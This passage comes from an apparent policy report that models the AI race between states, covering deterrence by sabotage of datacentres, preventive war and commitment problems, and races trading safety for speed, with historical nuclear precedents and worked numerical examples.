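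This example also supports their critics. If such a threat protects the American power grid, it may also protect the power plant beside a datacentre, which Hendrycks has suggested as a target. An attack on the plant would be smaller than one on the whole grid, but the attacker could not be sure that Washington would see it that way.

The RAND commentary also objected that a state that halts its project loses much the same thing as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose success is worth 100, the attempt costs 10 and rivals have a 70 per cent chance of stopping it. The attempt is still worth 20 on average, while giving up is worth nothing. The threat of sabotage would deter the state only if a strike also did other harm, such as a long blackout, worth more than about 29. Harm on that scale would make retaliation more likely.

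Hendrycks and Khoja respond that threats can help even if the rival keeps going. The rival would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and it might choose less risky methods. If it refused all talks and hardened its sites, other states would have ample evidence of its intentions. But that evidence would help them decide when to escalate, which would do little to prevent a war. A mutual halt might be a better answer to the RAND point, because two states that stop together keep roughly their present positions, while a state that stops alone falls behind. Delaney thinks China would probably accept limits of its own if it were worried enough to attack American projects.

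The two sides also disagree about whether strikes would succeed. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that the victim could rebuild datacentres or move the work elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would be comparatively easy. An attacker could stop one training run by disabling a single site, but holding back a whole national programme would take a much larger campaign. The argument that sabotage could delay a rival's programme is therefore stronger than the argument that it could stop it.

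Wildeford and Delaney doubt that governments would start down this path, because governments regard training AI as normal and firing missiles at datacentres as unthinkable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change, as they did for nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

In the IAPS review, Delaney gives a rough estimate of the chance that Chinese attacks would make the United States back down, assuming that the United States leads. He puts the chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it at 70 per cent. If it did, he sees a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and after such a delay, a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. These are one researcher's judgements, and because they assume actual attacks, they don't give the chance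 that threats alone would keep the peace.

### When one side is more exposed

The argument so far assumes that the two projects are about equally vulnerable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explicitly states a related condition for stability, that each side has enough ability to see and sabotage the other's work.

Suppose one state trains its models in a few enormous datacentres, while the other has spread its work across hidden sites. A bid by either state creates an expected loss of 66 for its rival. A strike averts 80 per cent of that loss if the first state is the target, but only 20 per cent if the second is, and launching it creates a loss of 20 for the attacker. The second state will strike the first's bid, because doing so averts a loss of 52.8. The first will not strike the second's, because doing so would avert only 13.2, less than the loss from striking. The threat of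 a strike therefore deters only the first state, and the second can make a bid.

The exposed state might respond by threatening something other than its rival's AI. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States would promise massive retaliation for any attack, harden its datacentres and conceal its progress. This would replace a contest over datacentres with a threat of wider war. They call the strategy risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits.

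A state with hardly any AI industry has a different advantage, because its victim has few AI targets to hit in return. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, since Russia cannot otherwise compete. Better security might stop Russian hackers, but Hendrycks and Khoja's worry about preventive war would then apply.

Equal exposure can also produce unequal losses. If the United States and China each destroyed one of the other's large datacentres, the country with more spare chips could resume sooner. Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power might leave it behind the United States even if both had the same models. A government with less computing power might fear a long exchange of small attacks and prefer one large strike at the start. That choice would undermine the gradual escalation that MAIM's supporters recommend.

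The weaker side might instead steal the stronger side's models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that companies cannot currently prevent determined states from doing this. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, counted theft as a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between rivals. If the leader secured its models but left its datacentres exposed, the follower could no longer catch up through theft, which is relatively peaceful, but could still use violent means.

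## Preventive strikes and closing windows

A government that expects to fall behind its rival can try to make a deal instead of attacking. Fighting harms both sides, so there should be some settlement that each prefers to war. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments sometimes fail to reach one. One reason, which explains preventive war, is that nobody can hold a rising state to a promise to be generous once it is strong. Its rival may therefore fight now, even if it expects no attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

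### The promise a rising state cannot keep

A simple model shows how large a shift in power must be before it leads to war. Suppose a rising state and a declining state share something of value every year, such as influence over a region. If they fight, the winner takes all of it for good. The rising state would win a war fought this year with probability *r1*, and one fought next year or later with probability *r2*. The war would cost the declining state *cD* and the rising state *cR*, as shares of the whole prize. The discount factor δ measures how much the future matters. At δ = 0.95, this year carries 5 per cent of the total weight and all later years together 95 per cent.

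By fighting now, the declining state can expect 1 − *r1* − *cD*. If it waits, the most its rival can offer is everything this year, which is worth 1 − δ. From next year the rising state could get *r2* − *cR* by fighting, so it will not settle for less, and the declining state can keep at most 1 − *r2* + *cR*. War is the better choice when

1 − *r1* − *cD* > (1 − δ) + δ(1 − *r2* + *cR*)

which simplifies to

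δ*r2* − *r1* > *cD* + δ*cR*

The left side is the shift in power, and the right side is what the two states would lose by fighting. The right side includes the rising state's losses because they make that state willing to concede a little more later.

Suppose *r1* = 0.5, δ = 0.95 and the costs on the right total 0.3. If the rising state's chance of winning goes up to 0.6, the left side is 0.07 and the two states can make a deal. If that chance goes up to 1.0, the left side is 0.45 and the declining state attacks even if its rival offers it everything for a year. The declining state attacks whenever the chance rises above about 0.84.

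The speed of the rise matters as much as its size. If the same state went from 0.5 to 1.0 in five yearly steps of 0.1, the left side would never exceed 0.07, and each year the two states could agree on terms slightly worse for the declining one. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) generalises this point, tracing several apparently different causes of war to large, rapid shifts in power. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) describes a paper that applies similar reasoning to AI. A country falling gradually behind loses more from a war than from its lower rank, but one facing an abrupt and decisive loss may strike before the window closes.

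Fearon himself doubts that AI would shift power that far. Rendall and colleagues cite his argument that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to disarm a nuclear state. If he is right, *r2* stays well below 1.0, and a frightened government would be mistaken to attack. The same article mentions a hope that AGI might help countries make binding commitments. That would address the problem directly but might come too late, because the declining state needs the commitment before its rival has AGI.

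Fearon's inequality is a stricter test than the strike condition, *e*(*pb* + *qw*) > *a*, because it compares fighting with the best available deal and not just with waiting. It also assumes that a war settles the matter permanently, whereas sabotage usually only delays the rival's project. At δ = 0.95, delaying a permanent shift by two years would spare the declining state only about 10 per cent of the loss, and a five-year delay would spare it about 23 per cent. A delay is worth much more if the attacker can use it to overtake its rival or to negotiate a limit on both projects.

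### Suspicion and patience

In the model above, power shifts by itself, as it might when one country's economy grows faster than another's. But states often choose to build weapons that shift power. *Known Unknowns*, a 2014 article by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, examines that choice. If a rival can see a state arming and would rather fight than let it finish, the state has good reason not to start. The threat of preventive war then keeps the peace, and it best deters the projects that would shift power most. This is the most optimistic version of the argument for MAIM.

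The result depends on the rival being able to see the investment. If the rival might miss a secret programme, a state may risk starting one, and the rival may attack on suspicion alone. Debs and Monteiro applied this argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which the Bush administration justified largely by weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

Using the earlier numbers, suppose a government cannot tell whether its rival has a secret project that would raise the rival's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1.0. With total costs of 0.3, the government would attack once it was about 68 per cent sure. If its estimates were accurate, nearly a third of the attacks it launched at that threshold would be against projects that did not exist. An innocent rival could try to prevent an attack by opening its sites, but showing that there is no secret project anywhere is much harder than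 showing what one building contains.

A government may also do better to wait. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, 2016) models a state that tries to build nuclear weapons while an opponent receives imperfect intelligence on its progress. In the model, the opponent attacks only when it believes the programme is close to success. Many programmes stall or end in a deal, so an early attack might use force where none was needed.

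Suppose a government would lose 20 units by striking a project and 100 if the project succeeded, and a strike would certainly end the project. If the project has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding within a year and a 30 per cent chance of collapsing by itself, then waiting a year and striking only if necessary has an expected loss of 15.6, so the government waits. If the chance of success is 30 per cent and the chance of collapse is 5 per cent, the expected loss from waiting is 43, so the government strikes now.

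A state can safely wait to strike only if it will get some warning that its rival is close to success. A nuclear programme has to produce enough enriched uranium or plutonium before it can make a bomb, which usually takes years and requires large plants. If takeoff were fast, an AI project might go from promising to decisive between two intelligence reports.

### From building site to copied model

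The best time to strike an AI project depends on how likely the project is to succeed and how much a strike would still set it back. The following table uses invented numbers for a rival's project at four stages. It counts a decisive advantage for the rival as a loss of 100 to the government and leaves out any fear of being attacked.

| Stage | Chance of a decisive advantage (*q*) | Share averted by a strike (*e*) | Loss averted | Evidence visible abroad |
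|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 10 per cent | 80 per cent | 8 | The site, but not its purpose |
| Training | 30 per cent | 60 per cent | 18 | Heavy computing, but not what the model can do |
| Internal use | 60 per cent | 50 per cent | 30 | Very little without a source inside |
| Deployment and copying | 90 per cent | 10 per cent | 9 | The model's abilities, which anyone can test |

A strike on a data center under construction could destroy computing capacity that took years to plan. The sites are also becoming easy to spot. West Point's Modern War Institute lists an 11-gigawatt campus in Texas and a 7.2-gigawatt one in Montana among the projects that technology companies are pursuing. But a campus of that size could serve ordinary customers just as well as a bid for superintelligence. A government that bombed one during construction would be acting on what its owner might do there years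 later.

Once training begins, the project is more likely to succeed, but an interruption may do less lasting harm because a developer that has saved copies of the partly trained model elsewhere can resume on other machines. Foreign analysts might infer that a large training run is under way, but they would struggle to predict the model's capabilities because even its developers do not fully know them.

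Developers often use a new model themselves before releasing it. If the model can do research without human help, the intelligence recursion that worries MAIM's supporters would probably begin during this internal use. The work would still need a lot of computing power in a few places, so a strike could slow it even if copies of the model survived. A strike at this stage averts the largest loss in the table, but foreign governments may not know that this stage has begun.

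After release, outsiders can test the model directly, which gives them much better evidence of what it can do. By then, the model may be running in many countries, and spies or competitors may have copied it, so destroying one datacentre would achieve little.

If a strike caused the attacker a loss of 20, a perfectly informed government would strike only during internal use. At that stage, a government that could not see inside the laboratory might still put the rival's chance at 30 per cent, as it did during training. It would wait, because it would expect a strike to avert a loss of only 15. By the time it learned the truth from the release, a strike would avert a loss of only 9, and the government would have unknowingly missed the period when a strike was worthwhile.

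A government that foresaw this might assume the worst about every large training run. If it put the chance of a decisive advantage at 60 per cent during training, it would attack, because a strike would appear to avert a loss of 36. Most of its targets might be ordinary commercial models. Better intelligence could prevent these mistaken strikes, but it would also allow a well-timed strike while a model was in internal use.

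### Followers and monopolists

The usual worry is that the country behind will attack the country ahead. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) used this worry to criticise proposals for an American race to superintelligence modelled on the Manhattan Project. For the sake of argument, they accepted the advocates' assumptions that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and prioritise their own survival. They added that the advantage would be decisive only if the new capability arrived suddenly and undermined the other side's nuclear deterrent.

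On those assumptions, China or Russia would have reason to see an American project as a threat to its existence. Either might calculate that a limited attack, by hacking or with conventional or even small nuclear weapons, would not lead to all-out war. Katzke and Futerman think non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely, because the attacker would expect milder retaliation.

They accept that a state could race without much risk of war in three situations. First, its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but this contradicts the assumption that motivates the race. Second, the state might keep its project secret, which they think is probably impossible at the necessary scale. Third, the rivals might believe they could win, which would give them a reason to race instead of attacking. This last exception only applies to a close race, so it offers little reassurance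 to an American government that wants a commanding lead.

Their doubts about secrecy are convincing for the datacentre itself but less so for what happens inside it. A government could build an enormous site in full view, describe it as commercial and conceal when its models begin to do research without human help. This secrecy might prevent an attack while the models are used only internally, but it would also increase suspicion of every other site.

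Burdette and Demelash (2025), in the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge the probability of preventive war to be low in absolute terms. They treat the question as political and ask what would follow if rapid progress towards AGI continued. Their analysis uses a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war and three scenarios for how the pressure to attack might lead to war. They also find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

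This reverses the usual picture, since the danger would come from the winner of the race. Fearon's inequality suggests one way this could happen. Suppose a state considers attacking to stop a rival whose chance of winning a war would rise from 0.5 to 1.0. The shift is worth 0.45, but both countries are still at full strength, so the costs might total 0.5 and the state does not attack. Now suppose a state already has AGI and a follower is about to catch up, raising the follower's chance from 0.1 to 0.5. That shift is worth only 0.375, but if AGI protected the monopolist well enough to bring the total costs down to 0.3, the monopolist would attack. The monopolist would also have seen what AGI can do, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly would be acting on a forecast.

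The disagreement between the two papers is narrower than it looks. Katzke and Futerman show what rational governments might do if they were sure that superintelligence would be decisive. In practice, governments may doubt this or realize it too late, which would keep the probability of war low without refuting the argument. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays, discusses whether the ambiguous period before AGI or the race itself is the greater danger. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the period after one state succeeds and before others catch up deserves at least as much attention.

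### A Washington report on strike options

In August 2026, Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official now at the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), considered what the United States might do if China were about to reach AGI first. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* is mainly a framework for analyzing how either country might gain or lose power as AGI approaches, but it also recommends a government exercise on when and how to intervene.

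Stokes discusses interventions ranging from diplomacy and stealing Chinese technology to cyberattacks and, finally, missiles and bombs. He suggests that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He describes physical attack as the most dangerous option and the most likely to escalate, but includes preventive strikes before China has AGI among the possibilities to study. In the strike condition's terms, he ranks the options largely by their cost, *a*.

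Some press accounts made this sound like a call to bomb China. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes wrote that the United States "should" try to sabotage the leader's systems. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, presented the same passage as describing what a "laggard state" could do. Wilkins's reading fits a list of options better. Still, Stokes does want the government to prepare. At an event in early September, he said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should work out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. This is sensible, because the evidence is likely to be weakest when a strike would achieve the most.

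The preparation could itself alarm China. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, an editorial in the Chinese state-run Global Times, called the report highly inflammatory and warned that former officials returning to government might turn its ideas into official policy. The editorial is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, but they might come to expect an American strike even if Washington had only been studying its options.

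In March 2026, three days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iran's Revolutionary Guards sent drones against Amazon datacentres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The Intercept (2026) describes this as the first deliberate attack on private datacentres in military history. Wildeford and Delaney had suggested a year earlier that governments would find firing missiles at datacentres unthinkable, which now looks too strong. But Iran was retaliating in an open war, and its targets were cloud datacentres in countries without nuclear weapons. A peacetime attack on a Chinese AI project would be far riskier.

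### The Soviet and Chinese bombs

The United States twice watched a hostile state approach its first nuclear test and considered stopping it by force. The first was the Soviet Union, whose test in August 1949 ended the nuclear monopoly the United States had held since 1945. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, argued soon after the war that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy the capacity of any non-allied country that began to make atomic weapons. The United States first tried to negotiate. Under its Baruch Plan of 1946, an international authority would have controlled atomic energy, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before the controls took effect, and neither government was willing to rely on the other's promise to act later.

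A preventive war would have been hard to win. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty two years later, and it knew little about where Soviet scientists were working. It had sent most of its wartime army home, while Soviet forces remained in central Europe. In May 1949, a military committee under General Hubert Harmon concluded that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously impair its ability to overrun Western Europe.

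American officials also thought they had more time. In July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency put the most probable date of a first Soviet test in mid-1953, but the test came in August 1949. Bas and Coe's model would favour waiting when a programme seems four years from success, but the agency's error shows how a government that waits can miss its chance to strike. The United States probably would not have struck even with an accurate estimate, because war was expected to do so much harm. Many Americans also found the idea of starting a war repugnant, and NSC-68, a major policy review of 1950, gave this as one reason to reject preventive war.

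China was a different problem in 1963 and 1964, because the United States by then had thousands of nuclear weapons and could have destroyed any Chinese site it found. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, the historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe how seriously President Kennedy took this option. In July 1963, he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

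The following spring, Robert Johnson of the State Department studied the case for an attack. He concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance enough to justify the political damage and military risks. American forces would remain overwhelmingly superior, and an attack might miss plants that intelligence analysts had not found. In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack and said they would rather let the test take place. China exploded its first bomb a month later. The bomb used enriched uranium, which surprised analysts who had expected plutonium.

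The reasons for restraint differed. In the Soviet case, the shift in power was large, but war would have been extremely destructive and might have failed. In the Chinese case, officials expected the shift to be small. Neither reason applied as strongly to Israel when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Israel regarded an Iraqi bomb as a threat to its survival, it had one main target, and Iraq was already at war with Iran. It struck before the reactor began operating because a later raid might have spread radioactive material.

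The Soviet case is the closest precedent for the kind of war that Burdette and Demelash consider relatively more likely, in which a state with a monopoly attacks to keep it. The United States let its nuclear monopoly end, which supports their judgement that such wars are unlikely in absolute terms. But the United States had too few bombs to defeat the Soviet Union without a general war, whereas a state with AGI might believe that it could disable a rival's project without one. If the rival's AGI also seemed likely to overturn the military balance, both of the reasons for Washington's restraint would be weak.

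## Why rivals may sprint even when they expect disaster

A government that fears a rival's AI project can attack it or try to finish its own project first. Finishing first may mean skipping safety work, and if the resulting system escaped control, the disaster would harm the country that built it as well as everyone else. Models of technology races show when the prospect of such a disaster would slow both sides down. These models are easiest to follow if we leave out the threat of sabotage at first.

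### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford, 2013) presents a model of an AI race that several later models build on. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety. Each unit of care reduces the team's speed by one unit. The fastest team wins, and its level of care is the probability that its AI does no harm. Teams also have a level of enmity, from 0, where a team values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

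*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalises this model and restates its solution for two rivals who know each other's capability. The leader takes as much care as it can without making it worthwhile for the follower to overtake, so its care equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader's care is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's care rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent.

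*Racing to the precipice* also found that extra teams can make a disaster more likely, especially if winning depends more on taking risks than on skill.

### When restraint can hold

In the model above, teams can adjust their care by any amount. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), reduces the choice to two options. Each of two countries either proceeds at a normal pace or accelerates by taking resources away from reducing risk. One of them will build AGI, and the first to do so gets *A* while the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both bear an expected loss *c*, which covers loss of control, misuse and war between great powers. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to finish first. If only one accelerates, the slower country finishes first with probability *x*, which is below 0.5.

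Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25, this gain is 20. The table shows what one country can expect for two invented values of *c*:

| Choices | *c* = 10 | *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country accelerates | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country accelerates | 70 | 50 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 30 | 10 |
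| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

When *c* is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 50, although each would get 60 if both held back. This prisoner's dilemma arises whenever (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) exceeds *c*. When *c* is 30, accelerating against a restrained rival leaves a country worse off, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. The expected loss only has to exceed 20, the gain from accelerating alone, not the full difference of 80 between finishing first and second.

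But mutual acceleration also remains an equilibrium. If the rival accelerates, a country gets 30 by doing the same and 10 by holding back. It would still be better off by 20 if *c* were 1,000, because it bears that loss either way. This follows from the assumption that a second accelerating country adds no risk, an assumption Abraham and colleagues suggest later work could change. If the second country added more than 20 to the expected loss, it would do better to hold back.

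The RAND report also has a version in which the countries earn something each year until AGI arrives. It finds restraint easier to sustain when AGI seems distant, provided that restraint earns more in the meantime. But accelerating seems more likely to earn more, since AI companies make money by releasing better models sooner. Suppose accelerating alone earned a country 2 more a year than mutual restraint. For restraint to hold, *c* would have to exceed 22 if the chance of AGI each year were 50 per cent, and 38 if it were 10 per cent, because the extra income would last longer. The countries could still sustain restraint by each threatening to accelerate permanently if the other cheated, but only if each could detect cheating.

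### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the source of the earlier formula for nuclear first strikes, is mainly about AGI. The finance scholar David Tan released it in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026. He argues that once a race is under way, the size of a shared catastrophe does not affect when rivals deploy.

In the model, the first government to deploy AGI is the leader and the other is the follower. Let *V* be the value of aligned AGI, meaning AGI that pursues the goals its makers intend, and π the chance that the AGI is aligned. *S* is the follower's share of the benefits, *I* is the leader's cost and *D* is what each government loses if the AGI is misaligned. Their expected payoffs are:

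Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A government deploys once leading is better than following. The expected catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both payoffs and cancels out of the comparison. Leading is better when *V* exceeds

*V*<sub>P</sub> = *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π)

But the leader's own payoff is positive only when *V* exceeds

*V*<sub>S</sub> = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π)

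Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region", where each government expects to lose by deploying but expects to lose more if its rival deploys first.

Suppose the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), the AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being aligned and deployment costs 10. *V*<sub>P</sub> is then 12.5 whatever the size of the catastrophe, while *V*<sub>S</sub> rises from 37.5 when *D* is 100 to 262.5 when *D* is 1,000. If AGI is worth 30 and *D* is 100, a government expects to lose 6 by leading and 20 by following. If *D* is 1,000, it expects to lose 186 by leading and 200 by following. Leading is better by 14 in both cases, although neither government would deploy if it were sure that the other would not.

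Even a government that waited for *V*<sub>S</sub> would deploy too early for the two countries taken together, because it would ignore its rival's losses. With *D* at 100, their combined expected payoff is positive only when AGI is worth more than 62.5.

Two of the paper's proofs contain mistakes. Proposition 2 says that the suicide region exists when *V*<sub>P</sub> is less than *V*<sub>S</sub>, but the condition printed as following from this contains *V*, which appears in neither threshold. The correct algebra, for *S* below one half, gives

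*D* > *IS* / ((1 − 2*S*)(1 − π))

Any positive *D* is therefore enough if the winner takes everything, but if the follower gets a fifth of the benefits, *D* has to exceed about 17 in the example. Proposition 3 gives *V*<sub>P</sub> − *V*<sub>S</sub> as the difference that grows with *D*, but it should be *V*<sub>S</sub> − *V*<sub>P</sub>, which rises from 25 to 250 in the example. Neither mistake affects the paper's main argument.

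The model also links safety to time. If developers spend time τ on safety research and learn at rate λ, the chance that their AGI is aligned is

π = 1 − e<sup>−λτ</sup>

Immediate deployment is almost certain to end in disaster, and each further year of research helps less than the one before. With an invented λ of 0.5 a year and *D* at 1,000, the thresholds change as follows:

| Years of safety research | Chance of alignment | *V*<sub>P</sub> | *V*<sub>S</sub> |
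|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 per cent | 25 | 1,567 |
| 2 | 63 per cent | 16 | 598 |
| 5 | 92 per cent | 11 | 100 |

After a five-year wait, AGI would be worth deploying for its own sake even if its value were far lower. But if AGI is worth 200, each government would rather deploy after one year than let its rival do so. The curve is an assumption with no data behind it, and it counts all the time before deployment as safety research, although a hurried project might do very little of it.

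The catastrophe affects the decision again if the governments disagree about whose methods are safer. Each may believe its own are, though at most one can be right. If a government thinks its own AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being aligned and its rival's only 75 per cent, *V*<sub>P</sub> falls from 12.5 to 6.25 when *D* is 100. When *D* is 1,000, *V*<sub>P</sub> falls below zero, so the government would deploy an AGI that was worthless in itself to prevent the rival from deploying one it considers more dangerous. Tan calls this the "saviour's trap" and says that the heads of leading AI companies have given similar reasons for competing.

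### Why the two models disagree

The RAND report concludes that fear of catastrophe can make restraint stable, while Tan concludes that such fear cannot slow the race. He attributes the difference to timing. Governments in the RAND model are deciding whether to start racing, while those in his model are already racing and each assumes that the other will deploy. The RAND model gives the same result as his in that situation, since *c* makes no difference once the rival has accelerated.

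A small addition to Tan's model, made for this report, shows how much depends on his assumption. Let *r* be the chance that the rival deploys if this government waits, and suppose that otherwise nobody deploys. If the winner takes everything, the threshold for deploying is

(*I* + (1 − *r*)(1 − π)*D*) / π

The catastrophe cancels completely only if the rival is certain to deploy, which gives Tan's figure of 12.5. With *D* at 1,000, a 10 per cent chance that the rival would hold back triples that figure to 37.5, and an even chance raises it to 137.5.

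The disagreement leads to different predictions about the effect of a serious but survivable AI accident. In the RAND model, an accident that raised both countries' estimate of *c* from 10 to 30 would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which both could hold back. Tan expects such a warning to achieve little unless it leads governments to change the payoffs, for example by agreeing to share the benefits of AGI. He adds that a warning could even speed up the race if each government trusts only its own methods.

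In 2026, Washington and Beijing both rejected calls to slow down, which suggests that each should put *r* fairly high. But a government that refuses for years to slow research might still balk at deploying a system that its own engineers expect to be disastrous, so Tan's assumption of certainty is probably too strong.

### A pause that lowers the risk

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, preprint, May 2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a state's own interest. In its model, each of two states chooses to race, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or to pause, with no such chance. The 15 per cent is based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that holds back can make everyone safer even if its rival keeps racing.

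A state that pauses is slower but can still win. If the rivals are equally capable and confident that superintelligence is possible, the paper's formulas give a state that pauses alone about an 18 per cent chance of winning. Its pause also lowers the overall chance of catastrophe from 15 per cent to about 12. The harm from a catastrophe therefore no longer cancels out of the comparison between pausing and sprinting, and if that harm is large enough, pausing is the better choice.

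The paper measures this cost, *C*, against a safe victory worth 1. When equal rivals compete for a prize that the winner keeps entirely, the formulas give three outcomes:

- If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects the other to race.
- If *C* is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

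When the states are unequal, it is also possible that the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. This danger is limited in the model from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, will not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

Pausing becomes more attractive if the states are less sure that superintelligence is possible, because they have less reason to give up safety for speed that may not bring victory. The two boundaries then fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

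The word "pause" is misleading, because even when both states pause in the model, one of them eventually builds superintelligence safely. This is closer to a slow, careful race than to a moratorium, so the model is a better argument for joint caution than for stopping. The model also assumes that enough care removes the risk completely.

Roussel and colleagues think that governments' estimates of *C* are rising, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but not that any government puts *C* above 1.6. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025.

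### What rivals know about each other

Supporters of MAIM want rivals to be able to see into each other's projects so that nobody strikes by mistake. This openness could also affect how much care the rivals take.

Emery-Xu and colleagues study this by adding luck to the Armstrong model. They call a race decisive when a small advantage in performance greatly improves the chance of winning, and they usually find decisive races more dangerous. They also compare races in which states know nobody's capability, each knows only its own, or each knows both. Races in which states know nobody's capability are never more dangerous than those in which each knows only its own, because a state that cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind has little reason to gamble on cutting safety.

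Knowing a rival's capability can make disaster more or less likely, depending on how decisive the race is. Two states may compete less if they discover a wide gap between them, but may abandon safety to get ahead if they discover they are level. The second effect can outweigh the first in a highly decisive race, so that openness increases the danger, while in a less decisive race openness reduces it. In one modelled case, openness becomes harmful once even a modest lead matters. At that point, a state with a lead equal to a tenth of the speed it could gain by dropping all safety work would win about 65 per cent of the time.

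An intelligence recursion would probably make an AI race decisive in this sense, because a project that began a few weeks earlier could pull away from its rivals. Openness might therefore calm rivals while the best methods are still uncertain but alarm them near the end of the race. Tan similarly concludes that the leader has time to be careful if inspections show that a rival is years from deployment, but that if they show one side is about to finish, the other may rush out an unsafe system.

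Historical examples from Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that information about a rival's progress can either slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Better information might have slowed that race. By contrast, the public launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 led President Eisenhower to give new priority to a delayed American satellite programme.

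These cases are better evidence about speed than about care, since a failed satellite launch does not threaten the world. The Manhattan Project is a closer parallel. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations suggested this was improbable, but he and his colleagues remained worried until the first test. The project continued partly because of uncertainty about German progress. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to help build the bomb if he had known Germany would fail.

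In the model, the danger is also greater when a losing project's tests can cause a disaster too. Each state then bears the full burden of its own caution but has less control over the overall risk, so it takes less care.

### Adding sabotage

Tan's model leaves out sabotage. The extension below is this report's own and untested. Suppose rivals stop a government's bid to deploy AGI with probability *m*. The government still pays *I*, but a stopped bid produces neither a prize nor a catastrophe. The advantage of leading over following now arrives only with probability 1 − *m*, so the threshold for deploying becomes

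*V*<sub>P</sub> = *I* / ((1 − *m*)(1 − 2*S*)π)

The threshold is the same if the other government makes one attempt of its own after a bid fails. In the earlier example, a 50% chance of sabotage doubles the threshold from 12.5 to 25, whereas making the catastrophe ten times worse had no effect. Sabotage can deter when shared catastrophe does not, because sabotage takes away a prize that only the leader would have won.

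This supports the case for MAIM, but the effect is small unless sabotage is very reliable. To deter a government that values AGI at 100, rivals would have to stop its bid more than 87.5 per cent of the time, or more than 98.75 per cent of the time if it values AGI at 1,000. The threat is therefore weakest against the governments that value AGI most.

Lasting damage would strengthen the threat, as in the earlier example of a blackout. If rivals stop 70 per cent of bids, destroying a datacentre worth 50 with each successful strike would raise the threshold from about 42 to 187.5, because only the government that made the bid bears that loss.

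Sabotage also shifts the suicide region without eliminating it. With *D* at 100 and an even chance of sabotage, the region runs from 25 to 50 instead of from 12.5 to 37.5. A government that values AGI at 20 would now hold back, but one that values it at 30 would still bid despite expecting a loss.

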